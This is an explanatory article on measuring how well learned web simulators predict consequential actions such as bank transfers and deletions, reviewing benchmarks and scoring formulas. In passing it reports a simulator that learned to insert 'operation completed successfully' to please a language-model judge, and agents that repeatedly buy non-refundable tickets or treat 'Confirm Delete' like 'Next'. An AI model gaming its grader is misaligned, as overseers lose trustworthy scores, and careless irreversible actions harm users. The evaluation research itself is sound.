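# Measuring the fidelity of learned web simulators on consequential actions

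## Learned web simulators and consequential actions

A learned web simulator, also called a "web world model", predicts what a web page or app screen will show after a user acts on it. The simulator is usually a large language model. The people who build simulators mostly work on web agents, programs in which a language model operates a browser for someone. The agent reads a page, chooses an action such as a click, reads the result and repeats. A simulator lets an agent practise, or compare the predicted results of several actions, without acting on the real site. This is only useful if the predictions are right, and a wrong prediction about making a payment matters far more than one about opening a menu.

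### What goes in and what comes out

Take an account page at a bank. It has a balance, a half-finished payment and a stored document. A text outline of the page might look like this:

```
[12] heading 'Current account'
[14] text 'Balance: £1,240.00'
[21] textbox 'Recipient' value 'R. Osei'
[22] textbox 'Amount' value '200.00'
[23] button 'Transfer'
[31] button 'Statements' (menu, closed)
[40] text 'Loan agreement.pdf'
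[41] button 'Delete'
```

The agent clicks element 23, "Transfer". The simulator receives the current page's outline and the click, and has to write the outline of the next page. If the bank accepts the payment, that page probably has a confirmation notice and a balance of £1,040.

Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, write the prediction as

$$s_{t+1} \sim P_\theta(\cdot \mid I, s_0, a_0, \dots, s_t, a_t)$$

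where $s_t$ is the page at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $I$ is the instruction and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pages, given everything so far, and draws one. Training adjusts $\theta$ until the next pages in a large log of real browsing become as probable as possible.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives nearly the same formula for a second simulator, but with observations $o$ in place of states $s$. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) treats a website as having a hidden state, only part of which the browser displays. The difference matters for the bank because the ledger and the customer's daily limit belong to the hidden state, while the simulator receives only observations, which are the pages. Simulators also differ in how many observations they use. The simulator of Chae and colleagues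 uses only the current page, while WebWorld can take in up to 30 turns of history, so a notice about a frozen card ten clicks earlier could still affect its prediction.

Each training or test example is a transition, which consists of the page before an action, the action, and the real page after it. Most scores compare the simulator's output with that real page.

### The forms a predicted page can take

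The listing above is a simplified accessibility tree, an outline of a page's buttons, fields and labels that leaves out styling and scripts. WebWorld uses it as its main format, and Xiao and colleagues convert some of the data into HTML, XML and Markdown so that the simulator can answer in those formats too. An advantage of HTML, the page's source code, is that software can render it as an image. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, an agent taps "Buy Now" in a phone app, and the simulator writes HTML for the next screen, which renders as a checkout sheet. Other simulators generate the pixels directly. *SeerGuard* (2026) classifies interface simulators into two main families, text prediction and pixel prediction.

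Some text simulators describe only what changes on the page. Chae and colleagues chose this approach because accessibility trees in their data averaged about 4,000 tokens (word fragments), and most of each tree repeated the previous page. They used a standard algorithm to match elements of the old and new pages, then listed which ones the action had updated, deleted or added. A language model rewrote the list as a short description, which the simulator learned to predict. WebDreamer, the planning system in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), can get similar descriptions from a general-purpose model by prompting alone. Its prompt, which is reprinted in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026), covers elements that appear, elements that disappear and content that changes. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*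 (2026) also divides earlier work into descriptions of change and structured pages.

The form of a simulator's prediction limits what an evaluator can check. "The page confirms the transfer" may be a fair description of the result, but it omits the account balance, so the evaluator can't compare that with the real one. A full page tree includes the balance, as one line among perhaps hundreds that did not change.

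### Why builders want simulators

Speed is one reason to simulate actions rather than try them on the site. Gu and colleagues timed agents on a sandbox copy of a classified-ads site. An agent that explored by clicking on the site, and backed up when a path went wrong, took 749 seconds per task. WebDreamer, which simulated the candidate clicks first, took 184 seconds, and an agent that did neither took 68. Xiao and colleagues also cite network delays, rate limits and anti-crawling measures on live sites.

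The other reason is that some actions cannot be undone. An agent that explores by real clicks needs to be able to back up. In a sandbox, the software can reset the site and replay the earlier steps, but a live shop cannot be reset. Gu and colleagues name submitting an order, creating an account and changing privacy settings as actions that make backing up very hard or impossible; Xiao and colleagues name sensitive forms and transactions. Chae and colleagues open with an agent that keeps buying the same non-refundable flight ticket. *Qwen-AgentWorld* explicitly rejects cost reduction as its purpose, but it also lists irreversible operations among the things that make real execution infeasible in some professional settings.

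So part of the case for simulators rests on actions like "Transfer", but the same property makes real examples of these actions hard to collect. WebWorld's largest set of browsing data comes from crawlers that pick actions at random on public websites, for three to ten steps per site. Such a crawler will presumably almost never reach a funded account with a completed payment form.

### Which actions are consequential

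A consequential action makes a lasting change to something outside the current view, such as an order, a balance, a post or a file, while navigation only changes what is displayed. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao et al., 2025) provides the most convenient published scale for distinguishing the two. Trained annotators assigned one of three risk tiers to each of several thousand actions on real websites.

| Tier | Definition | WebGuard's examples | On the account page |
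|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that change no lasting state; the user can undo them at once, and they do not reach beyond the immediate context | Following a link, using the search bar, typing a review without submitting it | Opening "Statements", typing an amount |
| LOW | Minor, reversible consequences for the individual user only, with no legal or ethical risk | Logging out, changing the language, adding an item to a cart | Switching the site to Welsh |
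| HIGH | Significant or irreversible consequences that may affect other people or carry legal, financial or ethical risk | Sending an email, deleting an account, posting a public review, scheduling a test drive | "Transfer" on the completed form, "Delete" with no recycle bin |

The word "or" in the HIGH tier means that an action can be HIGH without being irreversible. For example, booking a test drive is HIGH, but the customer can usually cancel it with a phone call. Here, an irreversible action is a consequential action that the user cannot undo, or can undo only at a cost.

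Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade the actions of AI agents in five classes, from R0 (no effect) through restorable, compensable and hard to recover to R4 (irreversible). True restoration requires three conditions: a full record of the earlier state exists, whoever acted can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A transfer to R. Osei meets the first condition, since the bank has records, but fails the other two. Even a successful undo can do damage. When Waghmare and Sufi undid an agent's edit to a text file by restoring the saved copy, they erased another writer's later changes in all eight cases where there were any.

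Other scales put the boundary in roughly the same place. *Task-State Governance* (2026) separates reversible actions, such as ticking a box on an unsent form, from "compensatable" ones, where a second action makes up for the first (a cancellation message after a mistaken notice), and from irreversible ones, such as deleting account archives or completing a financial settlement. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) classes moving funds as irreversible and writing an internal case note as reversible. Both scales therefore treat "Transfer" as irreversible. The class of "Delete" depends on the site, because a recycle bin that keeps items for 30 days would put it one class lower until that period ends.

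### Why the type of input does not settle it

Simulators receive each action as a short command (click this element, type this text, go to this address), which doesn't show the action's tier. Benchmark papers sometimes count these commands by type. In WebWorld's data, clicks make up 77% of all actions, going to an address 10% and filling in a field 5%. But opening the "Statements" menu and sending £200 are both clicks, and their commands differ only in the element number.

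A button's label helps predict whether clicking it is consequential, but less than one might expect. Many banking sites have a "Transfer" menu item that opens an empty form and a "Transfer" button under the form that sends the money. Zheng and colleagues found that language models make mistakes in cases like this. One model rated a click on "Checkout" as HIGH risk when the button led to the next step of a booking and committed the user to nothing. In a US passport application, a model overrated the risk of ticking a checkbox to acknowledge the privacy terms. That action is SAFE, since the legal consequence comes only with the final "Submit". *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes the opposite failure, in which an agent treats "Confirm Delete" exactly as it treats "Next".

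Harmless-looking commands can also have lasting effects. WebWorld's action table lists closing a tab under browser and navigation. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that held unsent text, then reopened them with the browser's restore function. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. Whether the text was lost depended on the page and the browser, which the command does not specify.

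Sorting transitions by consequence requires someone to examine what each action did on that page in that situation, which click counts don't show.

### How a prediction about a consequential action can be wrong

On the account page, four kinds of error are possible.

| Error | What really happens | What the simulator predicts |
|---|---|---|
| False success | The bank refuses: the daily limit is used up | "£200 sent", balance £1,040 |
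| False failure | The bank sends the £200 | An error notice, balance still £1,240 |
| Wrong amount or object | The bank sends £200, or deletes the loan agreement | Balance £1,220, or a different document gone |
| Missed side effect | The bank sends £200, charges a £3 fee and emails the recipient | "£200 sent", balance £1,040, no fee and no email |

False success is the error with the most direct evidence. Xiao and colleagues report that WebWorld tends to produce "overly optimistic outcomes" that suit whatever the agent just did. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a related problem during training, when a language-model judge was scoring the predictions. The simulator began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which raised its scores without making its predictions more faithful, so the team added countermeasures.

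The training data may have the same effect. Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful runs in the part of WebWorld's data where agents carried out set tasks. Both teams also removed transitions in which the page did not visibly change. They did so sensibly, because most such cases come from slow loading, and the Qwen Team adds that a simulator trained on them learns to copy the old page whatever the action. But the page also stays the same when a "Transfer" button does nothing because the limit is used up, so the filter would discard that case too.

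When an agent uses the simulator to decide whether to act, a false failure is often a cautious error, because the agent holds back. False failures could do more harm when an agent trains in the simulator. If payments that went through keep appearing to have failed, the agent may learn to press the button again, and on a real site it would then buy the same non-refundable ticket two or three times.

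An error in the amount is easy to overlook when the rest of the predicted page is correct. For example, £1,220 and £1,040 differ in only two digits.

A prediction can miss a side effect even when everything it states is true. Hu, Cristea and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Plausible Prediction*, give the example of an agent about to install a software update from an unverified source. The simulator correctly predicts that the update will install successfully but omits that nobody has verified the source. They call such a prediction a "false-safe future" if it supports going ahead when the applicable policy requires the agent to ask first or to stop. The missing fact in their example is a circumstance of the action, not one of its effects, but leaving it out can mislead whoever relies on the prediction in the same way as leaving out a fee.

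### The question for the scores

Published scores for web simulators are mostly averages over many transitions. Suppose a share $p$ of the transitions in a test set are consequential, and write $A_{\text{nav}}$ for the simulator's accuracy on the rest and $A_{\text{con}}$ for its accuracy on the consequential ones. The overall score is

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{nav}} + p\,A_{\text{con}}$$

If $p = 0.02$ and $A_{\text{nav}} = 0.90$, which are invented but not absurd values, a simulator scores 90.2% when it gets every consequential action right and 88.2% when it gets every one wrong. A reader would take that gap for noise. For the reasons above, counting clicks does not give the real value of $p$.

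The question is therefore whether published benchmark scores reflect $A_{\text{con}}$ at all, or mainly how well a simulator predicts menus, links and search results. The answer depends on which transitions each benchmark contains, which parts of the page its score compares, and whether a false success lowers the score more than a misplaced heading does.

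## Next-state accuracy

Next-state accuracy is how often a simulator correctly predicts the page that follows an action. Some tests compare the predicted page directly with the real one. Others mix the real page with wrong ones and check whether the prediction identifies the real one, so the score also depends on how the evaluator chose the wrong pages.

In the earlier example of the £200 transfer to R. Osei, the bank might respond to the click on "Transfer" with a confirmation, a refusal because the customer has reached the daily limit, or a confirmation that names a different payee. A test can catch a mistake about the transfer only if it can tell these three pages apart.

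### A choice between two pages

In 2024, before training their own simulator, Chae and colleagues tested whether existing language models could predict what a click would do. They recorded people carrying out 100 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of sandbox websites. For each item, a model received the current page, the correct action and two candidate next pages in random order. One candidate was the real next page, and the other was the wrong page from the same browsing session whose text most resembled it, as measured by difflib, a Python text-comparison tool.

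Chae and colleagues chose this format because it is easy to grade. If the models had written whole pages, the team would have needed people or a language model to grade them, and they saw no consensus that language models could grade pages well.

GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 54.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People did far better. On 100 items, guessing scores between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a single model's score of 55% would be weak evidence that it could predict outcomes better than chance. These models are long out of date, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

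Selection by text similarity can produce candidates that are hard to tell apart. In one published item, a user clicks "Add to Wish List" on the page for a fruit tea. Both candidate pages have the title "My Wish List" and nearly the same links in the same order, and the printed parts differ mainly in their element numbers. Presumably the session visited the wish list twice. A model could correctly predict that the click adds the tea to the list and still fail this item.

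For the transfer, the same method would probably produce an easy item. A session with a successful payment to R. Osei contains the account page, the form at several stages and the confirmation. The wrong option would most likely be one of the earlier pages, so a model that assumes every payment succeeds would correctly pick the confirmation. A refusal page would be an option only if the bank had refused a payment during that session, and a confirmation for another payee only if the person had made a second payment. The test can check whether a model expects the session to advance to a new page, but it will rarely catch a model that wrongly predicts success.

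### Exact matching

In exact matching, the simulator writes the next state, and a program marks it correct only if it is the same as the real one. This method needs no candidate pages and suits small worlds with fixed rules, such as the text games used in much of the early work.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 such games, with each state written as a list of objects and their properties. It scored static transitions, in which nothing changes, separately from dynamic ones. GPT-4 got at most 73.9% of the static transitions right and 59.9% of the dynamic ones. A copy baseline, which returns the current state unchanged, would get every static transition right and every dynamic one wrong. The team sampled up to ten of each for every action verb, so the copy baseline would score somewhere near 50% if the two were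 averaged together.

Wang and colleagues also separated the direct effect of an action from what happens next in the environment. When a player turns on a tap, the direct effect is that the tap is on, and the further effect is that a cup in the sink fills with water. GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of the direct changes but only 49.7% of the further ones. A £3 transfer fee is like a further effect, because it follows from the click but isn't shown on the button. GPT-4's errors were also concentrated on properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, and predicting a new bank balance requires arithmetic.

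*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied exact matching to five text environments. Given the real history up to a step, the simulator had to predict both the environment's response and whether the task was now complete. A prediction counted as correct only if both matched. The table compares the best result from prompting a general-purpose model with three examples to the result from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that the team trained on recorded transitions.

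| Environment | Content | Best prompted model | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | Simple science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | Exploration games | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | A simulated online shop | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | Calls to software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

The simulator had a large advantage in the first two environments, where its scores were near-perfect. Li and colleagues gave it a full description of the starting state, including what was inside closed cupboards, which they could not do for WebShop. The equivalent for the bank would be to include the ledger and the remaining daily limit in the simulator's input, which would make a refusal much easier to predict.

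Requiring identical wording also lowers some of the scores. Li and colleagues call the TextWorld figure a conservative lower bound, because several sentences can describe the same state. On StableToolBench, they also measured word overlap with the real response on a scale from 0 to 100, and the trained model averaged 79. Since 48.9% of its answers matched exactly, the rest must have averaged about 59, but exact matching counts them all as failures.

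In principle, exact matching is the strictest check on a transfer. A prediction is marked wrong if it shows success when the bank refuses, names the wrong payee, or gives a balance that is off by a digit. But a real confirmation page usually carries a payment reference and a time, which no simulator could guess. A prediction with the right payee, amount and balance would then score zero, the same as a prediction that the bank refused the transfer. On such pages, every simulator, good or bad, would score close to zero.

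WebShop is the closest of the five environments to a consequential setting, but it is hard to tell from its 79% accuracy how well the simulator predicts purchases. Checking out ends the session, so each session contains at most one purchase among its searches and page views. Li and colleagues found that the simulator drifted from the real shop over long sessions mainly because it could not reproduce the varied search results. If its single-step errors have the same cause, most of the 21% it got wrong involves product lists, and the average would hardly change if it got every checkout wrong.

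Exact matching is harder to use on full websites. *DynaWeb* (2026), which presents a method for training web agents inside a simulator, divided its evaluation data by how much of the page an action changed. For actions that updated part of the current page, the simulator's description of the change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of the data involved a move to a substantially different page. For these moves, *DynaWeb* describes exact matching as less informative and uses a language-model judge instead, which gave an average score of 3.4 out of 4.

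This split follows page layout and has little to do with an action's consequences, so neither score would show how well the simulator handled irreversible actions. Clicking "Delete" to remove one row from a list would fall in the group with the 97% match rate, along with opening a menu. A transfer that leads to a separate confirmation page would fall in the judged group, along with following a link.

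### Matching against the outcomes of other actions

Agents use simulators to compare actions, so *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* tests whether the predicted result of an action can be used to pick out its actual result from those of other actions on the same page.

This requires data in which different people or agents did different things on the same page. The team merged recorded browsing sessions from WebArena's websites wherever two sessions passed through the same page. If one session continued by opening a menu and another by following a link, the merged page had two known outcomes. They found 7,730 such decision points in 2,839 sessions and made 30,920 pairs of outcomes from them.

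For each pair, the simulator receives the task, the history, the current page and one of the actions, and writes a prediction $\hat z$ in free text. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then acts as judge. It receives the prediction and two real pages in random order: $s^{+}$, which followed the action, and $s^{-}$, which followed a different action from the same page. The judge does not receive the task, the current page or the action, so it has to choose on the basis of the prediction alone. In training, the simulator's reward is

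$$R = \mathbf{1}\left[J(\hat z, s^{+}, s^{-}) = s^{+}\right] + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where the first term is 1 if the judge $J$ picks the right page and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a reward for answering in the required format. The benchmark uses the same choice on pairs that the team kept out of training, and guessing gives 50%.

The team compared its simulator with WebWorld-8B, which writes whole page trees, and WebDreamer-7B, which was trained to write short summaries of what will happen. It also repeated the comparison with two judges that were not used in training.

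| Simulator | Qwen3-32B as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Llama-3.1-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by predicted-state matching | 80.8% | 81.3% | 79.3% |
| WebDreamer-7B | 74.5% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.2% | 74.1% | 76.0% |

The new simulator is ahead with every judge, but its lead over WebWorld depends heavily on the judge, falling from 10.6 points with Qwen3-32B to 3.3 with Llama. WebWorld's predictions average 413 tokens, against 92 for the new simulator. Part of the larger gap may come from Qwen3-32B's difficulty in using a long page tree, even when the tree contains the right information.

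To isolate the effect of the training objective, the team also trained the same base model, Qwen3-8B, on the same data to reproduce the full accessibility tree of the next page. This version scored 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, while the base model scored 62.9% without this training. Learning to write out the page seems to have made the model's predictions less useful for distinguishing the results of different actions.

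The test can catch a simulator that confuses a harmless action with a consequential one. In one example from a forum site, the action was to choose which forum to post in. The new simulator predicted that the list of forums would open. WebDreamer-7B predicted that the "Create submission" button would be clicked and the post submitted. If the other page in the pair showed the submitted post, a judge would probably match WebDreamer-7B's prediction to it and mark the prediction wrong.

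Each pair compares the results of two different actions, so the pairs don't test whether a simulator can distinguish between possible outcomes of the same action. On the account page, the other recorded actions might be opening "Statements" or deleting the loan agreement, and a prediction of "£200 sent to R. Osei" is easy to tell from the result of either. If the bank accepted the payment, no pair includes the refusal page or a confirmation for another payee.

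The result could be worse if the bank refused the transfer. The real next page would then be the form with an error notice, and the alternative might be the same form with the "Statements" menu open. A prediction of "£200 sent to R. Osei" fits neither page, but the judge has to pick one. It might well pick the error page, which mentions the transfer, and the benchmark would then count a false prediction of success as correct.

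The merging method could in principle supply better pairs. Two sessions might reach identical-looking account pages, one with £500 of the daily limit left and the other with nothing. Clicking "Transfer" would then lead to a confirmation in the first session and a refusal in the second. Using the confirmation and refusal pages as a pair would test directly for false success, as long as the history in the simulator's input contained some sign of the limit.

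### Retrieval and swapped actions

*Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LGWM, a simulator that predicts the numbers an image encoder would produce for the next screenshot, instead of generating text or an image. An image encoder is a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. A program can then compare the prediction with any real screen by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues trained LGWM on about 1.8 million transitions, mostly from phone apps and simplified web tasks.

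The retrieval test ranks about 100 screens from the same dataset, including the true next screen, by their similarity to LGWM's prediction. The true screen came first 68.3% of the time, averaged over five datasets. A memorisation baseline, which finds the most similar training example with the same type of action and returns the screen that followed it, scored 44.6%. Picking at random would give about 1%. LGWM has clearly learned more than a lookup of past cases, although the lookup alone achieves nearly two thirds of its score.

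Zhang and colleagues also checked whether LGWM was just copying the current screen. Its predictions had an average similarity of 0.618 to the true next screen and 0.245 to the current one. The copy baseline, which used the current screen as its prediction, had a similarity of 0.230 to the true next screen.

Another test measured how much the prediction depends on the action. The team replaced the recorded action with a different one, made a new prediction, and checked whether the original or the new prediction was closer to what happened. If the action made no difference, the original prediction would be closer half the time.

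| Change to the action | Original prediction closer to the truth |
|---|---|
| A different type, such as a scroll in place of a tap | 89.1% |
| A tap on a different target | 80.0% |
| The same tap, moved by 5% of the screen | 61.8% |

In the middle row, the prediction for the wrong target was at least as close to the truth as the prediction for the right target one time in five. In a bank app, the two targets could be "Transfer" and "Statements", so the test is relevant to consequential actions. However, it does not compare different outcomes of the same tap.

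Retrieval would be an easy test of the transfer. The other hundred or so screens come mostly from unrelated apps and tasks, so a prediction that looks roughly like a payment confirmation would probably rank the right screen first. The refusal page for this particular transfer would almost certainly not be among them. Even if someone added a confirmation with a different payee, LGWM might not be able to tell the two confirmations apart, because its encoder shrinks each screenshot to 224 by 448 pixels, which leaves a letter or digit in ordinary text only a few pixels wide.

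Zhang and colleagues' main benchmark is more tightly controlled, with 222 pairs of examples built around screens that ask for login details. In each pair, the same screen appears once after an action that should lead to it, such as tapping "Sign in", and once after an unrelated action, such as tapping "View order". The second case imitates an attack that tries to steal a password. Because the two screens are identical, a program that uses only the resulting screen cannot beat chance. LGWM achieved an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.5 for chance. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen legitimate case.

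This design forces a simulator to use the action, but only to make a coarse distinction, since a login screen looks very little like an order page. To test for false success, an evaluator would need to keep the page and action the same and vary the outcome.

### How the wrong options set the score

Zhang and colleagues' 68.3% and the 80.8% from predicted-state matching are not on the same scale. Suppose a simulator's prediction beats each wrong page with probability $r$, independently of the others. With $k$ wrong pages, it ranks the true page first with probability

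$$A_k = r^k$$

For LGWM, $k$ is about 99, so a score of 68.3% corresponds to $r \approx 0.996$, and the memorisation baseline's 44.6% corresponds to $r \approx 0.992$. If Zhang and colleagues had used one random wrong screen per item instead of 99, their simulator would have scored about 99.6% and the baseline about 99.2%, shrinking the gap from 24 points to about 0.4. This calculation is rough because real screens are not equally hard to rule out, but it shows how much a score can depend on the format of the test.

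A test of simulated bank transfers should offer the refusal page as a wrong option when a transfer succeeds, but it also needs enough transfers that the bank refused, with a separate score for them. Suppose the bank refuses 5% of the transfers in a test set, and the simulator has to choose between the confirmation page and the refusal page for each one. A simulator that always predicts success would score 95% while getting every refusal wrong.

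*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) includes some items built this way. Its 1,632 items come from software development, business systems, games, mathematics and science, and customer dialogues. They do not use web pages but raise many of the same problems. The team ran each final action in working software to obtain the correct response. To score a prediction, a program first checks values, order and error messages, ignoring harmless differences in format. A language-model judge then decides the cases the program cannot settle.

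One group of 112 items tests whether a simulator predicts a failure when, and only when, the real system would fail. Saban and colleagues paired some impossible actions with a "valid twin", a similar case in which the action goes through. For the bank, a pair could be a transfer above the daily limit and one within it. The team also removed items solvable by simple shortcuts.

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, got 49.57% of all items right, and the next best, Grok 4.6, got 28.13%. One failure was a clear case of false success. Qwen 3.8 Max predicted that a player in a game would craft another item, but the action failed because the player had already reached a crafting limit set eleven turns earlier. A simulator that fails to track a customer's daily limit would make the same mistake.

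Across all 20 models, accuracy was higher on items where the correct response was an error or refusal (53.16%) than on items where the action succeeded (16.16%). This difference does not show that models find refusals easier, because almost all the error items are short, while many of the others are very long. Within item families that contain both types, the gap shrinks to 4.57 points.

Another GlobeBench result that seems highly relevant to side effects needs the same caution. Average accuracy was 43.49% when an action changed nothing and 5.10% when it also changed things it did not name. But 945 of the 977 items in the low-scoring group are long audits that the team assigned to it by design. An audit asks for a long answer that depends on events throughout the history, and one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. Saban and colleagues confirmed the wider effects for 24 items by comparing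 the state before and after the action, and accuracy on those was 51.88%. The low average therefore mostly reflects how hard the audits are, and 24 items are too few to show whether side effects are difficult in themselves.

GlobeBench also has an irreversibility category, which tests whether something destroyed stays destroyed until a valid action restores it. The category contains 18 items, about 1.1% of the benchmark, so a model that went from getting all of them wrong to all of them right would raise its overall score by about one point.

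## Scoring the elements that change

A few important elements have little effect on the score of a large page, just as a few irreversible items have little effect on the average of a large benchmark. Most actions change only a small part of what the browser displays, so a score that compares the whole predicted page with the whole real one mostly reflects how much of the old page the simulator repeated. An element-level change score avoids this by counting only the elements that the action added, removed or altered.

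### A deletion on a long page

Suppose the accessibility tree for a shop's list of orders has 400 elements. A user clicks "Delete" next to one order. The six elements in that order's row disappear, and an "Order deleted" notice appears at the top. The real next page has 395 elements, 394 of which were on the old page.

Write $O$ for the elements of the old page, $N$ for those of the real next page and $P$ for those of the predicted page. Over all elements,

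$$\text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap N|}{|P|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap N|}{|N|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap N|}{|P| + |N|}$$

Precision is the share of predicted elements that are on the next page. Recall is the share of the next page's elements that the simulator predicted, and F1 combines the two. The copy baseline predicts the old page, so it misses all seven changes but still has a precision of 394/400, a recall of 394/395 and an F1 of 99.1%.

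To score only the changes, write $D$ for the changes between the old page and the real next page, and $\hat D$ for the changes between the old page and the prediction. Each change is a removal, an addition, or an update together with its new text. Then

$$\text{precision}_\Delta = \frac{|D \cap \hat D|}{|\hat D|}, \qquad \text{recall}_\Delta = \frac{|D \cap \hat D|}{|D|}, \qquad F_{1,\Delta} = \frac{2\,|D \cap \hat D|}{|D| + |\hat D|}$$

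The copy baseline predicts no changes, so its recall is 0 out of 7 and its F1 is 0. The table also shows three other predictions for the same click.

| What really happens | Prediction | F1, all elements | F1, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop deletes the order | Copy of the old page | 99.1% | 0% |
| The shop deletes the order | Right row gone, notice worded wrongly | 99.7% | 85.7% |
| The shop deletes the order | Wrong row gone, notice correct | 98.5% | 14.3% |
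| The shop refuses and adds an error notice | Row gone, "Order deleted" | 99.0% | 0% |

Over all elements, the four predictions score within 1.5 points of each other, even though one removes the wrong order and another is a false success. The scores also depend on page length. On a list of 40 elements, the copy baseline would get 90.7% for the same deletion, so a failure looks about ten times smaller on a page ten times as long.

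The change-only formula needs an extra rule for clicks that change nothing, such as those the site rejects without showing a message. If the simulator correctly predicts no change, the sets of predicted and actual changes are both empty, and F1 becomes zero divided by zero. An evaluator could give full marks for these predictions instead of dropping them.

### A wrong balance and a wrong banner

Scoring only the changes keeps the copy baseline from scoring well, but it still treats every change as equally important. Suppose the £200 transfer goes through and the bank updates the account page in place. A confirmation appears, the balance falls to £1,040, the two form fields empty, and an advertising banner changes, for five changes in all. A prediction that gets only the balance wrong scores 80%, the same as one that gets only the banner wrong.

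Partial credit for similar text would make this worse. "Balance: £1,220.00" and "Balance: £1,040.00" have the same character in 16 of 18 positions. A scorer that gave credit in proportion would deduct about 2 points for the wrong balance, but up to 20 for a banner with completely different text.

A different problem arises when the bank opens a separate confirmation page. Say the account page has 120 elements and the confirmation page has 60, with 40 in common. The click then causes 100 changes, 80 removals and 20 additions. A simulator that predicts everything correctly except the amount scores 99%, because it gets credit for each old element that disappears. Counting only the additions would lower the score only to 95%, because the amount is just one of the 20 added elements.

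### Pairing elements and describing the differences

Before counting changes, a program has to work out which old element corresponds to which new one. Chae and colleagues found that the element numbers in the tree can change when the browser reloads a page, so the program cannot rely on them. They instead calculated a mismatch score for every pair of an old and a new element, based on their names, their roles (button, link, text) and the distance between their locations. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then found the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total score. Unpaired elements are candidates for additions and deletions, and paired elements with different text are updates.

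This method can mismatch identical buttons. If every order has its own "Delete" button and a row in the middle disappears, the rows below it move up. If location means position in the outline, the closest match for each remaining button is the old button in the same position, which leaves the last button on the old page unmatched. The program would correctly identify the missing order number but report the bottom row's "Delete" button as missing instead of the one from the row that disappeared.

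However, Chae and colleagues' pseudocode does not list deletions. It collects only the new page's elements that have no match on the old page, and it returns the entire new page whenever that page is shorter than the old one. The order list shrinks from 400 elements to 395, so the language model that writes the change description would receive all 395 elements, with no list of the six that disappeared. The working code may differ, but if it matches the pseudocode, the method helps least with deletions.

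To evaluate the simulator, Chae and colleagues split the real and predicted descriptions into sentences and calculated

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{sentences in the real description that the prediction covers}}{\text{all sentences in the real description}}$$

Chae and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether the prediction contained the information in each sentence. On 100 examples, coverage was 43.0% for the trained simulator, 33.9% for GPT-4o and 33.5% for GPT-4o-mini. This coverage score uses neither ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, nor BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, although Xiao and colleagues describe the evaluation as using both.

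Coverage is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalize false additions. A prediction that covers every real change and also invents a £50 refund still gets 100%. If the real description of the transfer has one sentence about the balance and one about the banner, getting either wrong lowers coverage by the same amount. For the order list, a prediction that removes the wrong row but mentions the notice would cover about half of a two-sentence description.

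The missing penalty matters because inventions were the most common kind of error. A computer science graduate or student ("a CS major") compared predictions with the real pages, and the team sorted 50 wrong predictions by type:

- 42% included things that should not have been there, such as products the shop did not sell.
- 26% misunderstood how part of a page works. In one case, the agent typed a new search without clearing the old text, and the simulator still predicted the desired results.
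- 24% were correct but too vague to be useful.
- 8% had other faults, such as skipping ahead to a later page.

Skipping ahead could be a serious error on a bank's site, where a simulator might predict a completed payment after a click on the "Transfer" menu item.

### Rating structure, content and function

*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang et al., 2025) trains a simulator to write the whole accessibility tree of the next page. To evaluate it, GPT-4o compares the predicted tree with the real one and assigns three scores from 0 to 3, which are then converted to percentages. Structural correctness covers the hierarchy of the page and its interactive elements, similarity covers the content, and the overall score covers whether the predicted page has the same function and meaning as the real one.

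| Simulator | Structure | Content | Function and meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 40.6% | 33.3% | 37.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 39.0% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B after one round of training | 49.2% | 37.8% | 43.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B after two rounds | 56.8% | 44.8% | 51.8% |

These figures average over predictions made different numbers of steps ahead. One step ahead, the final simulator scored 76.0%, 63.6% and 72.9% on the three measures. Four or more steps ahead, it scored 50.5%, 39.9% and 45.3%.

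The published prompt gives GPT-4o the two trees but neither the previous page nor the action, so it cannot identify what the click changed. In the order-list example, a copy of the old page is almost the same as the real next page, so the copy could easily score 2 or 3 out of 3 for structure. Fang and colleagues don't report scores for a baseline that copies the previous page, which would show how often this happens.

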